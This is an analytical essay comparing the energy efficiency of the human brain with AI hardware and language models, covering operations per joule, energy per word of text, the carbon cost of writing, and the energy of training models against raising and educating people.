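Carlsmith wrote the survey to help forecast when AI might match people, not to compare energy use. Earlier forecasters such as Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had tried to predict the year when affordable computers would match the brain's computing power. But hardware is useless without the right software. In machine learning, training produces the software, and it takes far more computing than running the finished system does. One image-recognition network in Carlsmith's survey needed about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to classify an image and about 10¹⁹ to train. His colleague Ajeya Cotra therefore used brain-based figures to help estimate when it would become feasible to train different types of AI system.

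A rough figure can still be useful for that purpose. If the computing power available at a given price doubles every two years, a tenfold error moves the forecast by less than seven years. But in an energy comparison, the same error can change whether the brain or the chip appears more efficient. Carlsmith also assumes that the computer has all the memory and communication it needs, although moving data takes a large share of a real machine's energy.

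### Brains and chips in TOPS/W

Olin-Ammentorp makes a simpler comparison by counting each synaptic event as one operation. With 10¹⁴ synapses, 0.7 spikes per second and 20 watts, the brain performs

0.7 × 10¹⁴ / 20 = 3.5 × 10¹² operations per joule

or 3.5 TOPS/W. With 10¹⁵ synapses it performs 35. Most of the 170 AI accelerators (hardware built for neural networks) in a survey that Olin-Ammentorp uses fall below 3.5 TOPS/W. Some approach or exceed it, especially those that calculate with 4-bit or 8-bit whole numbers. If the trend continues, the gap could close within about a decade.

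The brain's figure is proportional to its firing rate. Lennie's estimate of 0.16 spikes per second would lower it to between 0.8 and 8 TOPS/W, while four spikes per second would raise it to between 20 and 200.

At least one recent chip is well within Olin-Ammentorp's range for the brain. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* cites Nvidia's figures for its R200 processor, which entered production in 2026. The chip can perform about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at 4-bit precision and draws 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, or 22 to 28 TOPS/W. That speed is 50 times Carlsmith's median estimate for an entire brain.

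However, this is a peak rate, which a chip reaches only if its arithmetic circuits never have to wait for data. For real work, *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* assumes 1 TOPS/W, to allow for data movement, cooling and underused hardware. It also assigns the brain 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 50 to 5,000 TOPS/W. It concludes that the brain is far more efficient because it assumes a faster brain and a less efficient chip than Olin-Ammentorp's comparison does.

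Another mismatch is that a count of synaptic events leaves out synapses that receive no spike, whereas a chip's rated speed usually includes multiplications by zero. Cerebras, which sells chips designed to skip these multiplications, says 50 to 98% of the multiplications on ordinary hardware are wasted this way. If so, an ordinary chip does 2 to 50 times fewer useful operations per joule than it is rated for.

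It makes more sense to leave out the brain's silent synapses and a chip's operations on zeros than to count them, because they contribute nothing to the result. If they were counted, updating 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses every millisecond would amount to 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, which would raise the brain's efficiency to between 5,000 and 50,000 TOPS/W.

### The exaflop brain

People often quote a much higher figure for the brain. In *Brain-Inspired Computing Can Help Us Create Faster, More Energy-Efficient Devices*, a blog post from NIST, the US standards agency, the researcher Advait Madhavan says that the brain performs "the equivalent of an exaflop", or 10¹⁸ operations per second, on 20 watts, and that Frontier, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, needs a million times more power (20 megawatts) to do the same. *The Human Brain Runs On 20 Watts Of Power* (Spalding, 2026)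 repeats both claims for a general audience.

The post gives no source for the exaflop figure. When a reader asked in the comments what "equivalent" meant and how it was measured, Madhavan pointed to an appendix of a 2008 report on brain emulation by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom at Oxford, which collects other researchers' estimates. According to Madhavan, these are all in the region of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ and are "back of the envelope" calculations. An exaflop is at the top of that range. Using the bottom figure, Frontier would need 1,000 times more energy per operation than the brain, rather than a million times more.

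The published estimates are also less independent than they look. Carlsmith found that most come from multiplying the number of synapses by a firing rate, and many are based on rates around 100 spikes per second, which he considers too high.

Other estimates near 10¹⁸ describe the computing power needed to simulate a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's own figures range from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a simple model of groups of neurons, through 10¹⁸ for a network of spiking neurons, to 10⁴³ for a simulation of the brain's individual molecules. Needing 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to run one of these simulations doesn't mean the brain performs 10¹⁸ operations per second.

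Frontier is also the wrong machine for this comparison. It reached an exaflop with 64-bit arithmetic, which many scientific calculations need, but Carlsmith expects 8 bits to be precise enough for modelling synapses. At their peak 4-bit rate, twenty R200 chips would reach an exaflop using about 40 kilowatts. Even if the brain performed the equivalent of 10¹⁸ operations per second, it would be 2,000 times, rather than a million times, more efficient than these chips.

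### One brain, five efficiencies

The table below divides five possible FLOP/s figures for the brain by its 20 watts. It compares the results with the R200's peak of about 25 TOPS/W and with the 1 TOPS/W that *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* assumes for real work.

| Brain's FLOP/s | Neuron model that gives roughly this figure | Operations per joule | Brain compared with chip at peak | Brain compared with chip in real work |
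|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Artificial unit, updated every 10 milliseconds | 5 × 10¹¹ | 50 times worse | 2 times worse |
| 10¹⁵ | Izhikevich's spiking model | 5 × 10¹³ | 2 times better | 50 times better |
| 10¹⁷ | Hodgkin-Huxley model | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 200 times better | 5,000 times better |
| 10¹⁸ | Smallest ELM copy of a rat neuron | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 2,000 times better | 50,000 times better |
| 10²¹ | Convolutional copy of the same neuron | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 2 million times better | 50 million times better |

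Changing only the neuron model moves the estimate from the brain being about as efficient as a chip doing real work to being 50 million times more efficient. A model that needs more arithmetic always makes the brain look more efficient, even if the extra arithmetic achieves nothing. Carlsmith's range covers the first three rows. His median would make the brain about 50 times more efficient than the chip, but his range runs from half as efficient to 5,000 times more efficient.

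The mechanistic method can produce figures that are too high, as applying it to a computer shows. A digital circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has about 3,000 transistors. Researchers who didn't know the circuit's purpose might allow one FLOP for every transistor that switches, and count up to 3,000 FLOPs for a single multiplication. Carlsmith takes such overestimates as a reason to think that the brain's tasks may need less computation than his range suggests.

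### Multiplying in the head

Counting the arithmetic that a person actually does can make the computer look far more efficient. If someone takes four seconds to multiply 23 by 17 in their head, their 20-watt brain uses 80 joules. The supercomputer El Capitan performs about 59 billion 64-bit operations per joule, so it needs 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ joules for one multiplication, nearly five trillion times less. Counting only the extra watt or so that mental effort adds reduces the person's figure to about 4 joules, which is still more than 200 billion times the computer's.

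By this measure, the brain performs 0.25 FLOP per second. Carlsmith's median estimate is 4 × 10¹⁵ times higher. His own example uses a harder task, multiplying two 32-bit numbers, which can have ten digits each.

Multiplying large numbers is an unfair test of the brain, because the brain did not evolve to do it. Carlsmith thinks recognising objects such as predators and food is a better test. But simulating neurons is an unfair test of a chip in the same way. The convolutional network needs about ten million multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) to imitate one neuron for a millisecond, and a brain with 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second uses 4 × 10¹⁴ of them to do one multiplication. The number of operations one machine needs to imitate the other depends on how different they are, so it doesn't measure the efficiency of either one.

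### How many bricks equal a steel bridge?

Carlsmith's bridge analogy helps show which of these numbers can support an energy ratio. Someone wants to build a brick bridge, but the only bridge they can learn from is made of steel. They might work out that 100,000 bricks are enough to do the job of the steel. But a better design might need only half as many, so 100,000 isn't necessarily the minimum. The steel bridge also isn't "really" 100,000 bricks, since it doesn't contain any.

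Suppose building the steel bridge took 10 billion joules. Dividing by the 100,000 bricks in the new bridge gives 100,000 joules per brick. This is the new bridge's break-even point. If each brick takes less than that to make and lay, the brick bridge will need less energy than the steel one did. The figure doesn't measure how efficiently the steelworkers made bricks, because they made none.

Carlsmith distinguishes four things that people might mean by the FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain, and sees problems with all of them. One is an analogy between the brain and engineered computers, which could include Olin-Ammentorp's comparison of synaptic events with multiplications. That comparison is informative about hardware. A synaptic event uses roughly 0.03 to 0.3 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while an operation uses about 0.04 picojoules on the R200 at its peak and 1 in real work. But these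 figures don't give a ratio of efficiencies, because the evidence on dendrites and unreliable synapses gives no reason to think that a synaptic event and an operation do equal work.

People might instead mean the FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks in a brain-like way. Each row of the table uses a different degree of likeness to the brain, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one. The row for a particular neuron model is a reasonable estimate of the FLOP/s needed to simulate a brain with that model, but it isn't a general measure of the brain's efficiency.

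Equivalence could also mean the FLOP/s needed by a system that people could actually find through training or engineering. This definition is useful for forecasting, but the FLOP/s estimate changes as methods improve, and so does the brain's apparent efficiency.

The remaining meaning is the FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks by any method. Only this meaning gives a defensible energy ratio, which is the break-even efficiency at which a machine would match the brain's energy use. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, a machine that performed 5 × 10¹³ useful operations per joule could match the brain on 20 watts. A machine that performed 10¹² per joule would need a kilowatt. Across Carlsmith's full range of FLOP/s estimates, the same machine would need between 10 watts and 100 kilowatts.

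The actual minimum may be lower, because the brain doesn't necessarily do a task in the most efficient way. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisers, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the best possible and use most of its resources. If so, the brain would be a good guide to the minimum, but Carlsmith did not investigate this.

Studying neurons is an indirect way to find out how much arithmetic a task needs. A machine that does the task with a given amount of arithmetic is the best evidence that this amount is enough.

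## Comparing energy per task

Counting finished work, such as translated pages, avoids the disagreement about how much arithmetic one neuron is equivalent to. Researchers then need only energy and output, both of which they can measure.

The difficulty in comparing energy per task is deciding how much energy to attribute to the task. A brain does many things besides the task, so only some of its power should count. A chip in a data centre usually works for many people at once, so its power has to be divided among them. For the comparison to be fair, the brain and the chip must also produce results of about the same quality.

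### Six joules a word

Olin-Ammentorp's figure of 6 joules per spoken word for the brain assumes the median speaking speed of about 200 words a minute. Most speech falls between 100 and 300 words a minute, which gives 12 joules a word at the slow end and 4 at the fast end.

The energy figures for machines come from ML.ENERGY, a measurement project at the University of Michigan. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*. They send typical requests to a graphics processor running standard server software and wait until the server is full. Then they divide the energy the processor uses by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it produces. Their chat models range from Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. Olin-Ammentorp used the project's public results for 12 language models on Nvidia's H100 and B200 processors and found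 that the models used clearly less energy per word than people do.

The comparison requires converting tokens to words. Olin-Ammentorp assumes two tokens a word, while Chung and colleagues count 10 tokens as about 7.5 words, or 1.3 tokens a word. The higher ratio raises the estimate of the machine's energy per word by about half, which works against Olin-Ammentorp's conclusion.

*Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer and larger set of measurements. One B200 GPU running Qwen 3 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, used 0.151 joules per token while handling up to 512 conversations at once. At two tokens per word, that is about 0.3 joules per word, a twentieth of the human figure.

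### What to charge the speaker for

Measurement can't determine how much of a person's energy to attribute to a sentence. If we count only the extra watt or so that mental effort adds, a word takes 0.3 joules, the same as Qwen on a full server. If we count the whole body's 100 watts, it takes 30 joules per word.

The one-watt figure suits the question of how much extra energy someone uses by talking instead of sitting quietly. Olin-Ammentorp counts all 20 watts because a brain cannot stop keeping its body alive. The same reasoning leads to the 100-watt figure, since a brain also cannot run without a heart and lungs. The 20-watt figure is a compromise between the other two and the hardest of the three to defend on principle.

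The human figure also depends on how fast the person produces words. A chatbot's reply usually reads more like edited prose than like talk, and people compose prose slowly. At 20 words a minute, a 20-watt brain uses 60 joules a word and a 100-watt body uses 300. For a considered explanation, 60 joules is probably a fairer figure for the brain than 6, which assumes the person never pauses to think.

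### From the chip to the data centre

ML.ENERGY counts only the energy used by graphics processors, which account for 50 to 70% of a data centre's power. Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a fuller count for the Gemini assistant. It puts the median text prompt in May 2025 at 0.24 watt-hours, or 864 joules. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours, the ordinary processors and memory beside them 0.06, machines on standby 0.02, and cooling and power conversion another 0.02. The whole system used 1.7 times as much energy as the AI chips alone. Applying that factor to Qwen raises its energy use from 0.3 to 0.5 joules a word.

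Counting only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres gives 0.10 watt-hours for the same service. Elsworth and colleagues calculated this narrower figure to show how much benchmarks can leave out.

Google doesn't say how long the prompts or replies were, so we can't convert its figure into joules per word. The 864 joules would run a brain for 43 seconds, a whole body for 9 seconds, or a 75-watt laptop for 12 seconds. A reply that saves someone several minutes of thought therefore takes less energy than their brain would have used in that time. But typing the question and reading the reply can easily take 43 seconds, so in many exchanges the user's brain probably uses more energy than the data centre.

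The Gemini figure is Google's measurement of its own product. Elsworth and colleagues ranked the models behind Gemini by average energy per prompt, then reported the average for the model that handled the median prompt. Very long answers use more energy but hardly affect that figure. It also goes out of date quickly, since energy per median prompt had fallen 33-fold over the preceding year, mostly because the models improved, while the brain's power use remains 20 watts.

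Published figures vary even for a single model. Elsworth and colleagues found that two benchmarks of Llama 3.1 70B differed sixfold, at about 580 and 3,600 prompts per kilowatt-hour. They expected the lower figure to understate real efficiency because that benchmark ran one request at a time.

### Why a chip needs many users

An ordinary language model uses all of its weights to produce each token. The processor can hold only a small part of them, so it fetches the rest from separate memory chips every time. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses figures of 11.68 picojoules for moving one bit from an H100's memory and 0.52 picojoules for one FLOP. Fetching a 16-bit weight therefore takes 187 picojoules, while the multiplication and addition that use it take about 1. For a model with 32 billion weights, fetching takes 6 joules per token and arithmetic takes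 0.03.

Fetching those weights also takes about 19 milliseconds at the H100's top speed of 3.3 terabytes a second. The arithmetic circuits are idle for most of that time, but the chip still draws power.

Batching spreads this cost. If 512 users each need their next token, the processor can fetch a weight once and use it 512 times. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token with a simple formula:

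E(b) ≈ (mb + k) / b = m + k/b

Here b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy each step uses regardless of batch size, and m is the energy each additional request adds. The energy per request is mostly k/b when the batch is small and approaches m as the batch grows.

The Qwen measurements give rough values for the constants k and m. Chung and colleagues found 0.209 joules per token at a batch size of 128 and 0.151 at 512, which gives k ≈ 9.9 joules and m ≈ 0.13 joules. Serving a single user would then take about 10 joules per token, or 20 joules a word, more than three times the talking brain's figure. Serving four users at once would bring this below 6 joules a word. Two measurements on large batches are weak evidence for a prediction about one user, but the k they imply is close to the 6 joules that fetching the weights should take.

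*Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues, 2026) measured how much energy small models use on one consumer graphics card, running one prompt at a time. Qwen 2.5 7B, with about a fifth of the larger model's parameters, used 2.48 joules per token, or 5 joules a word, which is nearly the same as a person's brain uses while talking. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, used only 0.27 joules per token, but a model that small is a poor substitute for a person. With a model loaded but idle, the card drew between 12 and 26 watts, about as much as a brain.

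Memory limits batch size, because the chip must hold a separate record of the text so far, called a cache, for each conversation, as well as the shared weights. In the 2025 benchmark, Chung and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Phi-3 Small could use less energy than the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 Mini, because Mini's cache takes three times as much memory and so fewer conversations fit on the chip. Larger batches also generate each user's text more slowly. For Llama 3.1 8B, slowing generation from the fastest setting to 77 milliseconds per token cut energy use by 44%, and the text still arrived faster than most people read.

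A brain stores each synapse's strength where the spike arrives, so it doesn't have to fetch weights. Olin-Ammentorp's low estimate is 0.7 × 10¹⁴ synaptic events a second. If a computer had to fetch 4.7 bits for each event at the H100's energy per bit, the fetching alone would take 3.8 kilowatts, or 190 times the brain's entire power. A chatbot with millions of users can spread this energy across them by batching their requests, but batching helps a robot much less because it has to respond immediately to its own surroundings.

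### Reasoning before the answer

Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Chung and colleagues measured Qwen 3 32B on ordinary chat without reasoning and on harder problems with reasoning. A chat reply averaged 627 tokens and 95 joules, while a solution averaged 7,035 tokens and 2,192 joules. The solutions were about 11 times as long, and each token took about twice as much energy because the longer texts filled the memory and cut the most requests that could be processed at once from 512 to 128.

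Those were different tasks, so part of the 23-fold difference comes from problem difficulty. Zähl and colleagues gave models the same 15 prompts with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised the energy per prompt from 879 to 3,590 joules for one small model and from 319 to 2,244 for another. Energy per token hardly changed, so nearly all the increase came from extra tokens.

Joules per word is a poor measure here because the user may want only the last few lines. If the answer itself has 200 words, 2,192 joules comes to 11 joules per useful word. But people also use energy thinking before they answer. That many joules would run a brain for 110 seconds, so if both get the right answer, the chip uses less energy than the brain on any problem that takes a person longer than that.

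The table compares these figures. The machine rows are based on two tokens per word, except the last row, which counts only the words in the answer.

| What is counted | Joules per word |
|---|---|
| Person talking, extra energy of effort only | 0.3 |
| Person talking, whole brain | 6 |
| Person talking, whole body | 30 |
| Person composing at 20 words a minute, whole brain | 60 |
| Qwen 3 32B, chip only, batch of 512 | 0.3 |
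| Qwen 3 32B, with Google's data-centre factor, batch of 512 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, home graphics card, one user | 5 |
| Qwen 3 32B with reasoning, chip only, 200-word answer | 11 |

A model in a busy data centre uses less energy than a brain to produce a short reply, unless we count only the extra watt the brain uses for the task. A private model at home has no clear energy advantage over someone talking, but it still uses less energy than someone composing text.

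### A page of writing

An early and much-quoted study of this kind compared carbon emissions instead of energy. In *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) concluded that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less carbon than a person per page of text, and 310 to 2,900 times less per illustration.

One comparison of human and AI writing uses Mark Twain's reported 300 words an hour as a typical writing speed, so a 250-word page takes about 50 minutes. An average American's emissions are 15 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, or 1.7 kilograms an hour, which comes to 1,400 grams for the page. An average Indian's emissions over the same time are 180 grams. For ChatGPT, adding a share of the emissions from training to an informal online estimate of those from running it gives 2.2 grams per query.

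The estimate of human emissions drew most of the criticism. In the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression about the state-of-the-art*, Stefan Pauliuk objects that a person's yearly emissions include those from holidays, home heating and public services, which have nothing to do with writing. (LCA, or life cycle assessment, is the standard method for this kind of accounting.) Pauliuk would accept counting the writer's food and office space. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, raised a similar objection in comments to VentureBeat and added that nobody outside OpenAI had the data to estimate ChatGPT's emissions properly.

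A more basic objection is that the writer goes on living either way. An anonymous commenter replying to JimDabell on the forum Hacker News argued that if a person emits 1,000 kilograms and the AI emits 1, handing over the job raises the total to 1,001 rather than reducing it to 1.

In a UC Irvine profile (2023), Tomlinson responds to such criticism by saying that AI does the work of a human collaborator, but concedes that compared with a word processor, "it's a train wreck". Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024) argue in a follow-up, *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*, that an employer effectively rents part of a person's life but pays a salary that supports all of it. That is a reasonable way to divide responsibility for emissions, but it doesn't show that emissions fall when the employer switches to AI, although the original headline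 encourages that reading.

The follow-up also gives figures in energy. A 500-word page took 0.02 kilowatt-hours with Llama 3 70B and 0.85 with an American writer, a ratio of 44. The model's figure is about 140 joules a word, far above Qwen's 0.5 and more than 20 times what a talking brain uses. It is still lower than the writer's because Ren and colleagues count a share of average household electricity as the writer's energy use, which comes to about 6,100 joules a word. Counting only the writer's brain, at the same slow writing speed, would cut the ratio from 44 to 1.7. The published ratio for an Indian writer is 3.4, but it is based on household electricity averaging only 40 watts per person, less than the writer's body uses.

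The original study's laptop comparison is more convincing, because a laptop, unlike the writer, can be switched off when the job is done. Tomlinson and colleagues estimated that a laptop emits 27 grams while someone writes the page, 12 times their figure for ChatGPT. Even if we count only the extra energy the writer uses to write, the comparison may favour the AI. At 300 words an hour, one extra watt adds up to 3,000 joules a page, or about three and a half median Gemini prompts.

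That margin disappears if the user needs several tries. Pauliuk points out that people often generate many AI drafts and pick one, whereas the figure of 300 words an hour already includes an author's corrections. Tomlinson and colleagues assume that the AI's text is good enough for its purpose and leave out revision, reasoning that both human and AI writing need it. They also warn that people may write much more when text is easier to produce, so total emissions could rise even if emissions per page fall.

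### Work with no fair comparison yet

Differences in reliability can be included in the calculation as long as both sides succeed reasonably often. If someone checks every attempt and rejects the failures, the energy per acceptable result is

(energy per attempt + energy of checking) / share of attempts that succeed

Suppose a model uses 2,192 joules per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, and a person needs five minutes to check each result. The person's brain uses 6,000 joules during each check, so an acceptable result takes about 13,700 joules on average. Most of that energy goes to checking, so a more efficient chip would save relatively little. If a person could do the job alone in ten minutes, their brain would use less, about 12,000 joules.

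As the success rate approaches zero, the energy per successful result grows without limit and the comparison stops being useful. No machine can yet be relied on to nurse a patient at home or look after a small child, so nobody can say how many joules a machine would need for either task. Olin-Ammentorp sees the same gap in tasks where a machine must react to unpredictable physical events and learn from them as it goes.

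A person sometimes cannot do a task that a model can. Chung and colleagues measured 1.16 million joules for a single clip from HunyuanVideo, a model that generates video from a written description. The clip has 129 frames, or about five seconds at cinema speed. The same energy would run a brain for 16 hours, but nobody can produce realistic film by hand in that time. A film crew could shoot the scene, but the comparison would then have to include the crew's lights, cameras and vans, and their brains would use very little of the total energy.

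## Comparing the energy cost of learning

Energy per task leaves out the energy used for learning. Sam Altman raised this point in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, in an interview held by the Indian Express newspaper during the India AI Impact Summit. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026), he was asked about the energy needed to train large models. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," Altman replied. He included 20 years of food and the evolution of "the 100 billion people that have ever lived" in that energy.

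According to Tom's Hardware, the complaint behind Altman's remark is that people compare AI with human thought as if the person had never needed to learn. Critics do make that mistake. For example, in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador and colleagues compare the more than 1,000 megawatt-hours used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, with the brain's 20 watts. But Altman then compared the energy that a trained model and a person each use to answer a question, and did not work out how training a model compares with raising a person.

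### Lifetimes in megawatt-hours

A 20-watt brain uses 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh) in 20 years (20 watts × 20 years × 8,766 hours per year). A 100-watt body uses 17.5 MWh in the same time and 22 MWh in 25 years. The body figures are a little high, because small children use less than 100 watts. An average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours of electricity a day (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*), so 17.5 MWh would supply it for about 20 months.

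Training a leading AI model takes far more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates 310 gigawatt-hours (GWh) for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The estimate starts from 246 million hours of work by H100 processors, each with a maximum draw of 0.7 kilowatts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 2.03 for the other hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because chips in training rarely draw their maximum:

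246 × 10⁶ × 0.7 × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 3.1 × 10⁸ kilowatt-hours

The number of processor hours is the weak point because it is based on vague public statements by xAI. Later models may well have used more.

Developers of open models publish better figures. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the power used by the processors that trained Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, and added an allowance for the rest of the data centre. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that training the first version of a Swiss family of models took about 5 GWh, counting only the processor modules.

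| Training | Energy | Brains running for 20 years | Bodies running for 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.315 GWh | 90 | 18 |
| GPT-3 | over 1 GWh | over 280 | over 57 |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 1.5 GWh | 430 | 86 |
| Apertus 1.0 | 5 GWh | 1,400 | 290 |
| Grok 4 | 310 GWh | 88,000 | 18,000 |

Olin-Ammentorp found a much closer match, with 25 years of human life using as much energy as training one model with 10 billion parameters. That calculation counts the whole body's 100 watts because all of it may help gather the signals a person learns from. But the resulting 22 MWh is only a fourteenth of the energy needed to train the smaller Olmo 3 model, which has 7 billion parameters.

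The amount of training text explains most of the difference. Training energy grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, and the smaller Olmo 3 model trained on about 6 trillion tokens. At the same efficiency, 22 MWh would be enough to train a 10-billion-parameter model on

6 × 10¹² × (22 / 315) × (7 / 10) ≈ 3 × 10¹¹ tokens

That is 300 billion tokens, about as many as GPT-3 was trained on in 2020. Olin-Ammentorp's equivalence is therefore reasonable for a model trained like GPT-3, but developers now train small models on around twenty times as much text.

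### The energy that learning itself takes

These lifetime sums count all the energy a body uses, including for breathing and keeping warm, as energy for learning. Nobody has measured how much of a human brain's energy goes to changing its synapses. *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning* estimates that learning takes fruit flies about 10 millijoules per bit. Flies that formed a long-term memory and then had no food died 20% sooner, so learning uses a noticeable amount of energy even in a small brain.

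The fly's figure of 10 millijoules per bit can't simply be applied to humans. At that rate, a human brain that used all its energy over 20 years, 3.5 MWh, for learning could store 1.3 trillion bits. The capacity of 10¹⁴ synapses at 4.7 bits each is nearly 400 times larger. Either human synapses use much less energy to store a bit than the fly's do, or most of that capacity never holds learned information.

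### Food, homes and teachers

The 100 watts include the energy in a person's food, but not the energy that farms, lorries and kitchens use to provide it. The broadest possible estimate would count all the energy the economy uses, including for food, heating, transport and schools. Epoch AI's figures for the United States, 94 quadrillion British thermal units a year among 340 million people, come to 81 MWh per person per year. Over twenty years that is 1,600 MWh, which is more than training the larger Olmo 3 model took. By this estimate, training Grok 4 took as much energy as about 190 American upbringings, instead of the 18,000 calculated from 100 watts.

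This comparison makes the machine look too efficient. The American total includes the heat lost in power stations, while Grok 4's 310 GWh includes only the electricity delivered. Gas turbines generating such electricity typically lose more than half of their fuel's energy, so counting fuel on both sides at least doubles the 190. More importantly, a child needs food and a home whether or not they learn anything, so counting that energy as part of learning is open to the same objection as counting a writer's holidays towards a page of text.

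Tracing energy use back to sunlight compares leaves with solar panels and adds no information about brains or chips. Some people include this step because crops store around 1% of sunlight and solar panels convert about 20%, but the data centre's advantage would reverse if its electricity came from burning wood.

If we count teachers' energy use as part of the energy needed to educate a child, we should also count the energy used by the people who wrote a model's training text. Six trillion tokens are about 4.5 trillion words. If people wrote 20 words a minute and used 100 watts each, writing them would take about 375 GWh, nearly 200 times the energy of all Olmo 3's final training runs. The actual figure is lower because some of the text is copied or machine-generated, and people wrote most of the rest for other reasons. Still, counting other people's work only for the child would make the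 comparison uneven.

### Whether evolution counts as pre-training

Evolution accounts for by far the most energy in Altman's tally. If each of the 100 billion people who have ever lived used 22 MWh, together they used as much as 7 million training runs the size of Grok 4's. If we counted all of that energy toward one person, any child would have used more than the whole AI industry. Divided among the 8 billion people alive today, it comes to about 275 MWh each, a little less than the smaller Olmo 3 model needed. These figures leave out the energy used by the animals that came before humans.

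There is a serious case for including the energy used by evolution, because animals are born with some of their brain's wiring already in place. A foal stands within hours of birth, and the fly's mapped wiring could steer a simulated body towards odours without any training. On this view, evolution resembles a model's initial training, although it worked by trial and error over hundreds of millions of years rather than by small corrections to weights. Childhood then resembles fine-tuning, the short extra training that adapts a finished model to a new job. Comparing childhood alone with a model's entire training would make the brain look more efficient than it is.

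Steven Byrnes thinks a model's training corresponds to a person's learning within one lifetime. In his analogy, the genome is like the code that engineers write to set up a learning system, and a person's knowledge is like the weights. People don't inherit knowledge of Mandarin or chemistry, and the genome's size also supports the analogy, since it holds less than one ten-thousandth of a bit per synapse.

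Byrnes would multiply Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's FLOP/s by about a billion seconds, or 31 years. The median estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives 10²⁴ FLOPs for a lifetime. Ostrovsky estimates that training a recent leading model takes around 10²⁶ FLOPs, about 100 times as many. Across Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, training the model takes between 1 and 10,000 times as many FLOPs as the brain performs in a lifetime. The energy calculations above don't have this uncertainty, because they don't require converting a neuron's activity into FLOPs.

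Byrnes's analogy seems better for comparing energy. Evolution still matters under it, because a good learning rule may take few bits to write down and still save a child a great many examples. But that role makes evolution a design process, comparable to the work of AI researchers. Models also benefit from human evolution, since people with evolved brains designed their chips and wrote their training text, but Altman counted evolution only in the human's energy use.

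### Failed runs

The energy used to design an artificial neural network can be measured. Training the final Olmo 3 models took 1.9 GWh, but Morrison and colleagues estimate that the whole project used 12.3 GWh, including the energy for generating artificial training data. Excluding data generation, 82% of the processor time went to development, meaning experiments, failed runs and tests of alternative designs. An earlier project by some of the same researchers used about half its computing for development. The share rose because modern training has more stages, and each one needs its own experiments. In the stage that mixes in specially chosen data late in training, development took 97.5% of the processor time.

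Final runs are also a small part of large companies' spending on computing for research and development. Epoch AI finds this at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. Morrison and colleagues cite a range of 10 to 23% for three major companies. If Grok 4's final run used the same share of its total development energy, that total would be 1,300 to 3,100 GWh. This estimate is loose because xAI is not one of the three companies, and experiments leave processors idle more often than final runs do.

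An estimate of the energy needed to train a known design again should leave out these runs, but an estimate of the energy it took to get a new capability should include them. In the second case, the estimate for humans may need to include an equivalent. Thousands of children study the board game Go intensively for each one who becomes a champion, while a Go program whose design already works can be trained again without thousands of other attempts. However, the children who don't become champions also learn to read, cook and look after one another, so their years of learning aren't equivalent to failed runs.

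### One model, a billion people

A company can copy a trained model as often as it likes, whereas each child has to learn afresh. Training Grok 4 took about as much energy as 18,000 bodies use in 20 years, so if a model like it serves more than 18,000 people, its training energy per user is less than one body uses in that time. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky. Grok 4's training energy of 310 GWh, divided among a billion people, is 310 watt-hours each, which a brain uses in 15 and a half hours. Taking the highest estimate for failed runs raises this to 3.1 kilowatt-hours each, which a brain uses in six and a half days.

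Dividing by the number of users makes the machine look better than it should, because a user may send only a few messages a week, whereas a person's education supports a working life. Dividing by work done is fairer. Someone who works 1,800 hours a year for 40 years works 72,000 hours, and spreading 17.5 MWh over them gives 243 watt-hours of learning for each hour of work. Ostrovsky estimates that a message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. The learning energy behind an hour of human work therefore equals the total energy of about 400 messages. Whether the hour of work is worth more than the 400 messages depends on the work and the messages.

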